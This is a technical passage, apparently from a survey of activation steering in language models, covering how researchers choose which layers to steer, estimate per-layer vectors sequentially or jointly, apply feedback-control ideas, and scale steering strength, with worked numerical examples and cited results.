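The most direct way to choose a layer is a sweep, in which the researcher steers one layer at a time, measures the behaviour on examples not used to compute the vector, and keeps the layer with the best score. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 32 rounds of testing at each steering strength. The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In a test of conscientiousness on Llama-3-8B, *TopoSteer* found that steering early layers barely changed the score, steering layer 15 raised it, and steering some other layers lowered it.

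Using a fixed layer saves this work but can lower accuracy. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) compared a layer one third of the way through the model with the best layer for each task. They built their steering vectors from the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for these kinds of tasks. On tasks such as naming a country's capital, using the best layer raised accuracy from 36% to 57% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 16% to 33% on Qwen3-8B. On tasks where the answer already appears in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 43% to 63% on Llama but only from 41% to 43% on Qwen.

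Testing every set of layers quickly becomes impractical as the sets get larger. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and more than 10 million sets of eight. Combining the layers that worked best alone takes fewer tests but is unreliable. When Nelwan and Wicaksono did this, adding a third layer could reverse the intended effect.

A sweep's result may also hold only for the kind of vector used. *SYNC* used sweeps to assign layers for seven behaviours in two models, once with difference-in-means vectors and once with trained vectors. The two kinds of vector were assigned the same layer in only 6 of 14 cases, and in one case they were 26 layers apart.

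### Steering a band of middle layers

A simpler rule, which requires no measurement, is to steer a short run of adjacent layers before or around the middle of the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, steered personality traits at layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled every vector to length 1 and used a strength of 1.0. In other models they steered layers at the same relative position, between 25% and 47% of the model's depth.

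Proportional mapping like this keeps the band at the same relative depth but changes the number of layers in it. In a 64-layer model, layers 8 and 15 become layers 16 and 30. Steering every layer in that range means 15 additions instead of 8, so the total change could nearly double at the same strength. Steering every second layer would keep the number of additions at 8.

The mapping also assumes that a behaviour develops at the same relative depth in every model. A small error in position may matter. When Cao and colleagues moved a four-layer band up by one layer, the share of answers showing their target behaviour more than doubled.

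A strength chosen for one model may not suit another. Li and colleagues found that steering changed the share of unsafe answers much more in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-27B or two Qwen3.5 models. They suggest that the larger models' safety mechanisms resist this kind of change, but a vector of length 1 may simply be too weak in those models. Kang and colleagues, who also used vectors of length 1, needed about ten times as much strength on Qwen models as on Llama models. Li and colleagues describe checks for unequal strength only on Llama-3.1-8B.

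The size of the change also varied between personas at the same strength. A persona with two traits had two vectors added at every layer. Their sum has length 1.4 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are parallel.

### Ranking layers by their examples

Computing a steering vector requires activations for examples with and without the behaviour, and a researcher can use the same activations to rank the layers without generating any steered text. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) trains a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of example apart, then keeps the few layers where the probe is most accurate. The researcher still has to tune how many layers to keep. Middle layers tended to work best. Steering may not work at a layer even if the concept is easy to detect there, as the failure of probe weights in *Stories in Space* showed.

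Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, avoid training probes and add almost no computation. They give each layer the score

S = D + C

D measures how well the layer separates the two kinds of example along the steering vector. It is the share of the variation in that direction that comes from the gap between the two averages. C measures how consistent the pairs are. It is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Neither can exceed 1, so the highest possible score is 2.

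We can calculate this score for the two pairs used earlier to illustrate a difference in means, where the steering vector was (2, −1, 0). The dot products of the activations with this vector are 3 and 7 for the examples with the behaviour, and 1 and −1 for those without it. The averages are 5 and 0, and the gap between them accounts for 25 of the total squared variation of 35, so D is 0.71. The two pair differences have cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.96 with the steering vector, so C is 0.79 and the layer scores about 1.5.

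*TopoSteer* ranks layers higher when their pair differences are more spread out. To measure the spread, it puts all coordinates on a common scale, treats each difference as a point, and computes the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. This ranking is surprising because an average represents a tight group of differences better than a scattered one. The calculation needs no extra passes through the model, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of pairs.

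The paper compared these rules on six personality traits, using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a steering strength of 1.0. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait, with layers selected using LayerNavigator's score.

| Model | No steering | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
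| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

Steering a second layer helped both Llama models considerably and made little difference to the Qwen models. Adding a third lowered the score in three of the five models. The paper also tested four other ways of choosing layers, including random choice. Across all five methods, going from two layers to three lowered the score in 17 of 25 cases, though often only slightly. The scores are probabilities for yes/no answers, so they don't measure whether a third layer made longer text less coherent.

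Layers chosen by LayerNavigator's score beat random layers by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. Choosing layers by separation alone did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 15 comparisons. However, *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that a similar measure of separation reliably identifies the best layer. Separation may therefore work well for some behaviours and models and poorly for others.

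TopoSteer's results don't clearly support its explanation that LayerNavigator overlooks how much the pair differences vary in length. The version of TopoSteer that keeps these lengths beat LayerNavigator in seven comparisons, lost in seven and tied in one. A version that rescales every difference to the same length, and so ignores this information, won ten, lost four and tied one.

With all these rankings, the researcher still has to choose how many layers to steer. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) steers only the layers where the averages for the two kinds of example have opposite signs along the chosen direction, so the number of layers depends on the examples.

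### Choosing parts that work together

A ranking scores each layer separately, although the layers will be steered together. Circuit methods instead look for parts of the model that are connected across layers. Saadatinia and colleagues find a circuit of linked SAE features and steer every layer that contains one of those features. If suitable SAEs already exist, finding the circuit takes about 38 seconds on one GPU for 500 examples on Gemma-2-2B.

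This procedure mostly selected features rather than layers, because the researchers had loaded SAEs for only a few layers of each model and the circuit could include only those layers. They did test how many links to keep. On Gemma, going from 30 links to 179 increased the reduction in toxicity only from 0.229 to 0.244, while median perplexity rose from 35.8 to 45.3.

Ernst and colleagues search all layers for individual neurons to change. They define a neuron as a single number in the output of an attention head. They first estimate how much changing each neuron would help the model give the right answer, and select a fixed number of the most promising. They then repeatedly re-estimate these effects with the current changes in place, replacing neurons and adjusting how strongly they change each one. This takes more computation than ranking the neurons once.

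With 64 neurons selected separately and given one shared strength, average accuracy was between 53 and 74%, depending on the model and the kind of task. The joint search raised it to between 86 and 98%. Some of the gain comes from giving each neuron its own strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better neurons.

In these experiments, steering fewer than 64 neurons worked much better when they were spread over several layers than when they were all in one. With 64 or more, a single layer could be enough. This suggests that the benefit of using more layers depends partly on how much the researcher can change at each one. The tests scored only the first token of each answer, so the results may not apply to long text. When the researchers steered longer answers from Gemma-2-9B, the selected neurons were mostly in the later part of the model, with almost none in the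 first third. Li and colleagues' band, which starts at 25% of the model's depth, would begin too early by this standard.

### Choosing layers while the model runs

The best layer may change during an answer. *SYNC* therefore chooses layers again at every token when it steers several behaviours at once. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each behaviour's steering vector. It averages this over the last 32 tokens and subtracts the average since the start of the prompt, because some layers have a high similarity throughout. A layer suits a behaviour if the result is high compared with the results for the other behaviours. Each behaviour gets its own layer for the next token.

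This method avoids a sweep and adds only a few vector calculations per token. On Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it had a stronger effect than both using fixed layers and merging the vectors in 21 of 28 cases.

However, SYNC steers far more layers while the model reads the prompt. It adds the average of all the steering vectors at every layer, usually less strongly towards the end of the prompt. For a set of four behaviours, the tuned setting was full strength throughout the prompt in both models. Each behaviour's vector is then added at a quarter of its normal strength at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which gives the same total strength as adding it at full strength at eight layers.

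Most of the method's advantage came from this first phase. Steering the prompt and then using fixed layers significantly improved on fixed layers alone in three of four tests. Changing the layers during the answer improved the results significantly further in only one test. The researchers measured only how strongly each behaviour appeared, so the results don't show whether changing layers frequently affects fluency.

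The number of layers can vary too. In *TopoSteer*, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained one component to rank the layers for each prompt and another to decide how many to steer. This requires testing candidate layers on many examples first, so it takes more computation than SYNC.

### Limits in published studies

The table shows how many layers several studies steered. The strengths aren't comparable between rows, because the vectors have different lengths.

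| Study | Model | Total layers | Layers steered | Strength | Number of layers tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 (layers 8–15) | 1.0 | No, adopted |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 4 (6, 12, 18, 24) | −4 to 2 | Yes, 1 to 4 |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 (3, 8, 16, 24, 29) | −4 to 2 | Only 1 to 4 |
| *TopoSteer* | Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1 to 3 | 1.0 | Yes, 1 to 3 |
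| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1 to 5 | 1, or less with more layers | Yes, 1 to 5 |
| van der Weij and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 5 (11–15), one per behaviour | −2 to 2 | No, adopted |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 2 (6 and 14), one per behaviour | 4 and 6 | No, adopted |
| *SYNC* | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | All for the prompt, then one per behaviour | −1.5 to 1.5 | No, adopted |

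The number of layers that can be steered without harm varied between experiments. In *TopoSteer*, steering two layers was often better than steering three, but Llama-8B still improved with a third. Steering four layers of Gemma caused severe damage with CAA vectors but not with CircuitSteer's, and the jointly trained vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* worked at every layer. Any maximum therefore applies only to a particular way of computing the vectors, and probably only to a particular model and behaviour.

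### When the prompts change

Most of these rules choose layers using a fixed set of examples, but users may phrase the same question in many ways. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether LayerNavigator still chooses the same layers when the wording changes. They used three programs to search for small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms or misspelling them, that made steering fail but kept the meaning similar. They then recomputed the steering vectors from the altered examples and ranked the layers again.

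Their abstract reports that the top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions, though some averages in the paper reach 20. In the main results, the average shift was five layers or fewer in 25 of the 36 combinations of model, trait and vector type. All the averages of ten or more came from vectors computed by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. With difference in means, the averages ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 layers.

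A layer choice can also be stable but wrong. Le and Le steered each layer separately to find the one that worked best. On Qwen3-14B with difference-in-means vectors, LayerNavigator's choice was one or two layers away from the best layer with the original examples. With the altered examples, the average distance was between 9 and 17 layers, although LayerNavigator's choice had moved by at most 5 layers on average. The best layer must therefore have moved further than LayerNavigator's choice.

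Several layers may work almost equally well, so these distances don't measure how much of the steering effect was lost. Ordinary typos should also do less harm than changes designed to defeat steering. Still, a sweep that includes reworded and misspelt prompts would give a more reliable choice than one with only clean examples.

Steering a band of layers offers some protection if the best layer shifts. When the best layer is near the middle of an eight-layer band, it can move by three layers and still be inside the band, whereas steering only the original layer would miss it. However, steering a band also makes a larger total change unless the researcher lowers the strength.

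### Why a layer limit also needs a strength

Limiting the number of steered layers does not by itself limit the total change, because the change also depends on the steering strength. Nelwan and Wicaksono prevented nearly all collapses by lowering the strength without steering fewer layers. Li and colleagues steered eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At strength 0.25, steering raised the share of unsafe answers less than describing the personas in the prompt did, but at strength 1 it raised the share far more.

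Multiplying the number of layers by the strength gives a rough estimate of the total change from steering. Eight layers at strength 0.25 and two layers at strength 1 both give 2. But the actual total also depends on how the vectors combine and what the layers do to them. The table shows the length of the total change after the last layer of an eight-layer band, if every steering vector has length 1.

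| Vectors and layers | All 8 layers at 0.25 | First 2 layers at 1 | Last 2 layers at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel vectors, layers copy them | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vectors at right angles, layers copy them | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Parallel vectors, each layer shrinks them by 10% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel vectors, each layer amplifies them by 10% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

When the steering vectors are at right angles to each other, steering two layers at full strength makes twice as large a change as steering eight weakly. If the layers amplify the change, steering the first two is riskiest, because their vectors pass through the most layers. If the layers shrink it, steering the last two has the largest effect.

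The two settings can also differ when their totals match. Each addition at strength 1 is four times as large as at 0.25, so it is more likely to push the stream out of a stable region immediately. Eight small additions disturb more layers directly, but the layers in between can absorb part of each one. A limit that other researchers can use must therefore specify the layer positions, the strength, and the length of the vectors relative to that of the residual stream.

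## Computing each layer's change with the earlier changes in place

In sequential estimation, researchers compute each layer's vector with the steering at all earlier layers already on, so the vector contains only the part of the difference that is still missing. This avoids counting the same difference more than once, which happens when researchers measure every vector on the unsteered model.

### One layer at a time

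Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known version of this procedure, Activation Transport, in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. They note that *Representation Engineering* had already used a similar approach. The procedure needs a few hundred source examples, such as toxic sentences, and a similar number of target examples, such as harmless ones.

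1. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at the first layer to be steered.
2. Fit a map that moves the source activations onto the target activations.
3. Run the source examples again with this map active, and record the activations at the next layer.
4. Fit the second map to these changed activations, and continue in the same way up to the last steered layer.

Let A(l) be the source activations at layer l, B(l) the target activations, f(l) the layer's whole computation and T(l) the map fitted from A(l) to B(l). The recursion is

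A(l+1) = f(l)( T(l)( A(l) ) )

B(l+1) = f(l)( B(l) )

The simplest map, Mean-AcT, adds the difference between the target and source means. Linear-AcT also adjusts the spread. For each number in the activation, it sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line to the pairs. If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8, the line is 2a + 2, where a is the source value, and it reproduces the targets exactly. Mean-AcT would add 4 to each source value and give 5, 6 and 7, which have the right average but too little spread.

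Sequential estimation takes only about two runs through the model, compared with one for the usual method, because each layer has to process the examples once to fit the map and again to pass on the steered activations. If the researcher fixes the strength in advance, they can merge the finished maps into the model's weights, so the maps add no computation when the model generates text.

In the earlier four-layer example, the natural difference is 1 at the first layer and each later layer adds 0.25, so steering with vectors from the unsteered model gave a total of 5.5 instead of 1.75. The calculation below repeats the example using sequential estimation, with the source examples starting at 0.

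| Layer | Target examples | Source examples, earlier steering on | Vector | Total after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The vectors are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to the natural difference of 1.75. After the first layer, each vector is just u(l), the part of the difference that is new at that layer. If steering causes attention to recreate some of u(l), the source examples are already closer to the target, so the next vector is smaller.

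Sequential estimation makes less difference when the model quickly removes an added change. *Stories in Space*, for example, used probes to show that the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers. Suppose each layer keeps 20% of an added change, while the words in the target examples hold the natural difference at 1. The sequential vectors are then 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, almost as large as the ordinary vectors, which are all 1. The ordinary vectors also do little harm here, because the total change never exceeds 1.25 times the natural difference.

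### Comparisons with vectors from the unsteered model

Rodríguez and colleagues compared sequential estimation with simultaneous estimation, which fits all the maps on the unsteered model. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, and a judge model assessed the continuations. They also measured each steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the simultaneous result first, then the sequential one.

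| Model, steered part and map | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attention, mean | 5.60 → 5.14 | 13.90 → 14.08 |
| Gemma, attention, linear | 5.75 → 5.06 | 14.04 → 14.21 |
| Gemma, normalisation, mean | 4.47 → 4.10 | 14.11 → 14.21 |
| Gemma, normalisation, linear | 4.40 → 4.14 | 14.54 → 14.79 |
| Llama, attention, mean | 6.73 → 5.60 | 9.35 → 9.56 |
| Llama, attention, linear | 6.55 → 6.68 | 9.38 → 9.56 |

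Without steering, 13.25% of Gemma's continuations and 15% of Llama's were toxic, so both kinds of estimation cut toxicity by more than half. Sequential estimation did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, but no gap was larger than the variation between runs. It also did better on a separate toxicity classifier in all six, by less than 0.1 percentage points each time.

The perplexity results are harder to explain by repeated counting. If simultaneous estimation adds too much, it should disturb the model more and so give higher perplexity, but perplexity was slightly higher with sequential estimation in every row.

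One likely reason is that the researchers steered the output of attention, or of a normalisation step that Gemma applies to the output of each attention and MLP part, rather than the residual stream. Each of these outputs contains only one part's contribution, while the residual stream also carries the difference built up by earlier parts. In the four-layer example, each layer's own output differs by 0.25 whether or not the earlier steering is on, so sequential estimation has nothing to correct. Real layers do respond to earlier changes, but the difference repeated from layer to layer is probably much smaller in these outputs than in the residual stream.

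The paper's formal definition may also explain the small gains, if the researchers' code follows it. As printed, the definition applies each map to the target examples as well as the source examples. Under Mean-AcT, both sets then move by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. To first order, the next vector would be the full natural difference again, as in simultaneous estimation. The recursion above steers only the source examples, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* does.

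That later paper ran the toxicity test again in 2025 and found larger differences. With Mean-AcT, sequential estimation lowered the share of continuations judged toxic from 5.20% to 3.23% on Gemma and from 6.56% to 5.09% on Llama. The drop on Gemma was well beyond the variation between runs. With Linear-AcT, the share fell less, from 5.37% to 4.13% on Gemma and from 6.55% to 6.47% on Llama. Perplexity on Wikipedia again rose in all four comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.47.

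In these experiments, sequential estimation therefore made steering more effective but no less damaging. To test directly whether it prevents damage, one could steer the residual stream at more and more layers with each kind of vector and compare coherence at equal toxicity.

### Steering as feedback control

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* treats sequential estimation as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that covers devices such as thermostats. A controller repeatedly measures the error, which is the gap between the state of a system and a target, and applies a correction. In a language model, layers take the place of time steps. The error is the remaining difference r(l), the target average minus the source average with the earlier steering on. If c(l) is the correction added at layer l, then in the notation used earlier

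r(l+1) = J(l)·( r(l) − c(l) ) + u(l)

The layer passes on whatever error the correction leaves and adds a new term, which the paper calls a disturbance. In the paper's derivation, the disturbance comes from example pairs whose errors and Jacobians differ from the average, and from error in approximating the Jacobians.

Ordinary steering corresponds to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. That multiple, called the proportional gain P, is the steering strength. The next table shows the error entering each layer when every layer copies its input and adds 0.25. A negative value means the source examples have moved past the target.

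| Proportional gain | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | 1 | Never |

The error never settles at zero, because each correction responds only to an existing error, and the next layer then creates a new one. A higher gain reduces the lasting error but makes the steering swing from one side of the target to the other. With these copying layers, the swings stop dying down at a gain of 2. The paper proves that the error stays bounded for gains between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M, where M is the largest factor by which a layer can amplify a change. The error settles fastest at a gain of exactly 1, where the correction cancels the whole error.

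To remove the lasting error, the paper adds two terms that engineers have used for a century:

c(l) = P·r(l) + I·( r(1) + … + r(l−1) ) + D·( r(l) − r(l−1) )

The integral term multiplies the sum of all earlier errors by a gain I. This sum can stay positive after the current error has reached zero, so the controller can keep adding the 0.25 that each layer requires. The derivative term multiplies the latest change in the error by a gain D. When the error is falling quickly, this term is negative and weakens the correction.

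Suppose P is 1 and I is 0.5, with no derivative term. The first layer has no earlier errors, so its correction is 1, and the second layer starts with an error of 0.25. The second correction is 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is too large, so the third layer starts with an error of 0.25 − 0.75 + 0.25 = −0.25. The earlier errors still add up to 1.25, so the third correction is −0.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.375. This correction pushes the source examples further past the target, to an error of −0.375. The negative errors then reduce the sum, and the error returns towards zero.

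| Error entering layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With integral (I = 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| With derivative too (D = 0.2) | 1 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The derivative term reduces the overshoot but does not remove it. In a model with only four layers, it would be better to leave out this integral term, because it increases the error at the fourth layer. A lower integral gain avoids most of the overshoot. At I = 0.25, the error never falls below −0.06.

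The paper's guarantees are also limited. The integral term fully cancels a disturbance only if the disturbance is steady and lies in directions that the layers can pass on. The proof that a derivative term reduces the first overshoot requires a suitably small derivative gain.

The researchers tested these predictions on a randomly initialised Llama-style network with 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each layer, they took the dot product of the average error with the average error at the start. With proportional steering, this number fell but reached a plateau above zero. Adding the integral term removed the plateau but first caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term made much smaller.

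The random network shows that this behaviour does not depend on training, and its 150 layers are plenty for the error to settle. But the measure captures only the part of the error that still points in the original direction. An error that has rotated by 90 degrees scores zero even if it is as long as before. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reported that a direction can rotate from layer to layer.

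In the toxicity test, adding both terms to sequential Mean-AcT lowered the share of toxic continuations from 3.23% to 2.90% on Gemma and from 5.09% to 4.36% on Llama. Both gains are within the variation over ten runs. When a second, larger judge model scored the continuations, the share fell from 3.70% to 3.40% on Gemma and from 5.73% to 4.90% on Llama, with much less variation. MMLU scores changed by half a point or less. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 14.92 to 15.22 on Gemma and fell from 9.83 to 9.56 on Llama, so the extra terms had no consistent effect on perplexity.

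In tests on Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, so an integral gain about a tenth of the one in the worked example gave most of the benefit. High integral gains made the results unstable when the proportional gain was low, and a small derivative term helped to prevent this.

"Feedback" refers only to how the researchers compute the vectors. They measure the errors on example texts and then store fixed vectors. The model receives these same vectors on every new prompt, even if its error there differs from the errors in the examples.

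### Training all layers together

Sequential estimation never revises an earlier map. The first map fits its own layer as closely as possible, even if a slightly worse fit there would make the later layers easier to correct. *LinEAS* (2025) argues that working through the layers in order only partly resolves the inconsistencies from fitting each layer separately, so it trains all the maps together.

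In each training step, the model processes source examples with every map active. A loss function measures how far the resulting activations are from those of target examples at each steered layer and adds up the results. Training then adjusts all the maps to reduce the total, so an error at a late layer can change a map at an early one.

The method compares distributions at each layer, because the source and target sentences need not come in pairs. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which builds on the method, describes the loss as a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. This distance is computed separately for each number in the activation, by sorting the values within each set and measuring the gaps between values of equal rank. Linear-AcT pairs values in much the same way. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) restates the approach and reports that summing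 these distances gave better results than measures such as the Sinkhorn divergence, which can compare whole activation vectors.

In the four-layer example, joint training with this loss would give the same vectors as sequential estimation (1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25), because these vectors leave no error after the addition at any layer. The two methods can differ when the maps are too simple to remove the error completely. Joint training can then balance the errors across layers, but it needs repeated forward and backward passes through the model, whereas sequential estimation has an exact formula for each map. *LinEAS* hypothesizes that joint estimation is necessary to keep the model useful while steering it.

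A loss based only on the final result gives training more freedom in how it divides the change among layers. In the example, any four vectors that add up to 1.75 produce the same final stream, including three zero vectors followed by 1.75 at the last layer. The reasoning and personality vectors described earlier were trained together using this kind of loss, and they outperformed single-layer vectors.

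*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies the idea to a small network that navigates a grid. It fits offsets at two layers together, with the objective of making the network prefer one of two routes. It then joins the offsets into one long vector and fixes that vector's length. A single strength therefore sets their combined size, which does not automatically increase when a second layer is used. The same scaling could be useful in language models, but a network this small provides little evidence about how their output would change.

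### Fitting each trait after the previous ones

Steering several behaviours at different layers raises a similar problem, because a vector for the second behaviour may no longer suit the model once the first is active. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues address this with Sequential Adaptive Steering. They tested it on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

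For each trait, they train a linear probe to distinguish text that scores high from text that scores low, and use the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector. They train the first probe on ordinary activations. They train each later probe on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors, at strengths drawn at random from a range that keeps the text stable.

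The random strengths tend to make the probe ignore the directions in which earlier steering moves the activations. Suppose high-scoring text for the second trait lies at (1, 1) and low-scoring text at (−1, −1), and the first vector changes only the first number. Without earlier steering, both numbers are equally useful, so the probe points along (1, 1). If earlier steering adds a random amount between −3 and 3 to the first number, that number becomes unreliable. The probe then relies mainly on the second number, and its direction turns towards (0, 1), roughly at right angles to the first vector.

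This method finds a direction for the new trait that should work whether the earlier traits are off, weak or strong, as long as their strengths stay within the range used in training. Unlike Activation Transport, it does not subtract the effect that earlier steering has already had. The probe is also trained on activations from its own layer, so it accounts for the form the earlier changes take there.

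The aim of the main test was to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5 based on the model's written answers to a personality questionnaire.

| | Perplexity | Normalised perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Probes trained separately | 27.16 | 2.73 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
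| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 14.54 | 1.46 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Sequential, random layers | 14.79 | 1.49 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The separately trained probes damaged the text more and changed the traits much less. Steering too strongly would not by itself explain this, because it would usually change the traits too. Hoppe and colleagues also report that their method reached higher trait scores than separate training at the same perplexity. Compared with the toxicity experiments, this is better evidence that accounting for earlier steering can prevent damage.

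The choice of layers also mattered. Steering at randomly chosen layers gave almost the same perplexity as the full method, but it barely changed the traits, and extraversion fell slightly instead of rising.

Even the full method raised perplexity by 46%, just under the 50% limit the researchers used when setting the strengths. A separate measure of text quality fell from 0.065 to 0.050, close to their limit of a 25% drop. Accuracy on two standard benchmarks did not change. Answers were limited to 20 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about repetition in long text. Hoppe and colleagues warn that each additional active trait lowers the safe strength for the others. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

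### When the vectors no longer fit

Sequentially estimated vectors depend on the steering strength used during estimation. In the four-layer example, steering at strength 0.5 during estimation leaves half of each error for the next layer, so the later vectors are larger. The table shows the total change that each set of vectors produces at two strengths. The natural difference is 1.75.

| How the vectors were estimated | Vectors | Total at strength 0.5 | Total at strength 1 |
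|---|---|---|---|
| Sequentially, at strength 1 | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Sequentially, at strength 0.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.63, 0.56 | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| On the unsteered model | 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |

A researcher who estimates the vectors at half strength and later doubles the strength adds 1.7 times the natural difference. Vectors estimated at full strength scale correctly in this example only because the layers are linear. In a real model, halving the first change may not halve its effect at later layers.

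The best steering strength may also differ from the one used to estimate the maps. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards seven concepts with sequentially estimated maps. With Linear-AcT, the concept was most evident at a strength of about 1, and the text quickly got worse above that. With Mean-AcT, it was most evident at about 2.5.

Changing which layers are steered causes a different error. If the researcher removes the first layer from the sequential set, the remaining vectors add up to only 0.75, less than half the intended change, because they were computed with the first vector in place. Adding a layer between two steered ones can make the total too large, because the later vectors were computed without it. A vector from the unsteered model doesn't have this problem when used alone. In the example, the last layer's ordinary vector is 1.75, which equals the natural difference.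 The researcher should therefore keep sequential vectors together as a set and, after any change to the steered layers, estimate at least all the later vectors again.

The vectors also depend on the examples used to estimate them. Rodríguez and colleagues note that their maps depend entirely on the sample and can express only what it contains. If users write longer questions or use another language, the layers may respond differently to the first vector, and the later vectors would then correct an error that is no longer there. Estimation also uses finished texts, so it measures how steering one layer affects later layers, but not how the words a steered model writes affect what it writes next.

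Even on the original examples, individual errors can be large when the average is correct. If one prompt needs a change of 0 and another needs 2, the average is 1. Adding 1 to both makes the average error zero, but it moves the first prompt 1 too far and leaves the second 1 short. The next layer's vector cannot correct this because it also depends only on the average.

One response is to let the steering strength depend on the input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* jointly trains the steering maps from *LinEAS* and a small classifier at each layer that sets the strength. Training with the *LinEAS* loss alone gave strengths close to 1 for every input, because that loss does not reward leaving an activation unchanged. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing activations that need no correction.

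*RAPTOR* (2026) goes through the layers in order and calculates the smallest steering strength that each prompt needs. At each layer, a probe gives the current score for the concept, and the researcher chooses a target score. The strength is the gap between the two scores divided by how much one unit of the steering vector raises the score. If the target is 2.2 and one unit adds 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.2 needs a strength of 4, while one that scores −5.8 needs 16. Because the calculation uses activations that earlier steering has changed, a layer that has reached its target needs no more steering.

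In the experiments, the steered activations reached the probe's target every time. The median strength usually ranged from single digits to the low tens, but some prompts needed far more. A method that always meets its target can therefore make very large changes on difficult prompts. Reaching the target shows that the probe's reading has changed, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

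## Limiting the strength and checking the output

The same steering strength can be weak in one model and excessive in another, so it helps to state each change as a fraction of the residual stream's length. Some methods restrict how steering can change an activation, or switch steering off where the text doesn't need it. None of these measures guarantees coherent text, so the researcher still has to test the output.

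### Strength relative to the stream's length

Let |h| be the typical length, or norm, of the residual stream at a layer. The relative strength is

r = a·|v| / |h|

If v has length 1, setting a = r·|h| gives a relative strength of r. For example, if |h| = 15 and r = 0.5, then a = 7.5.

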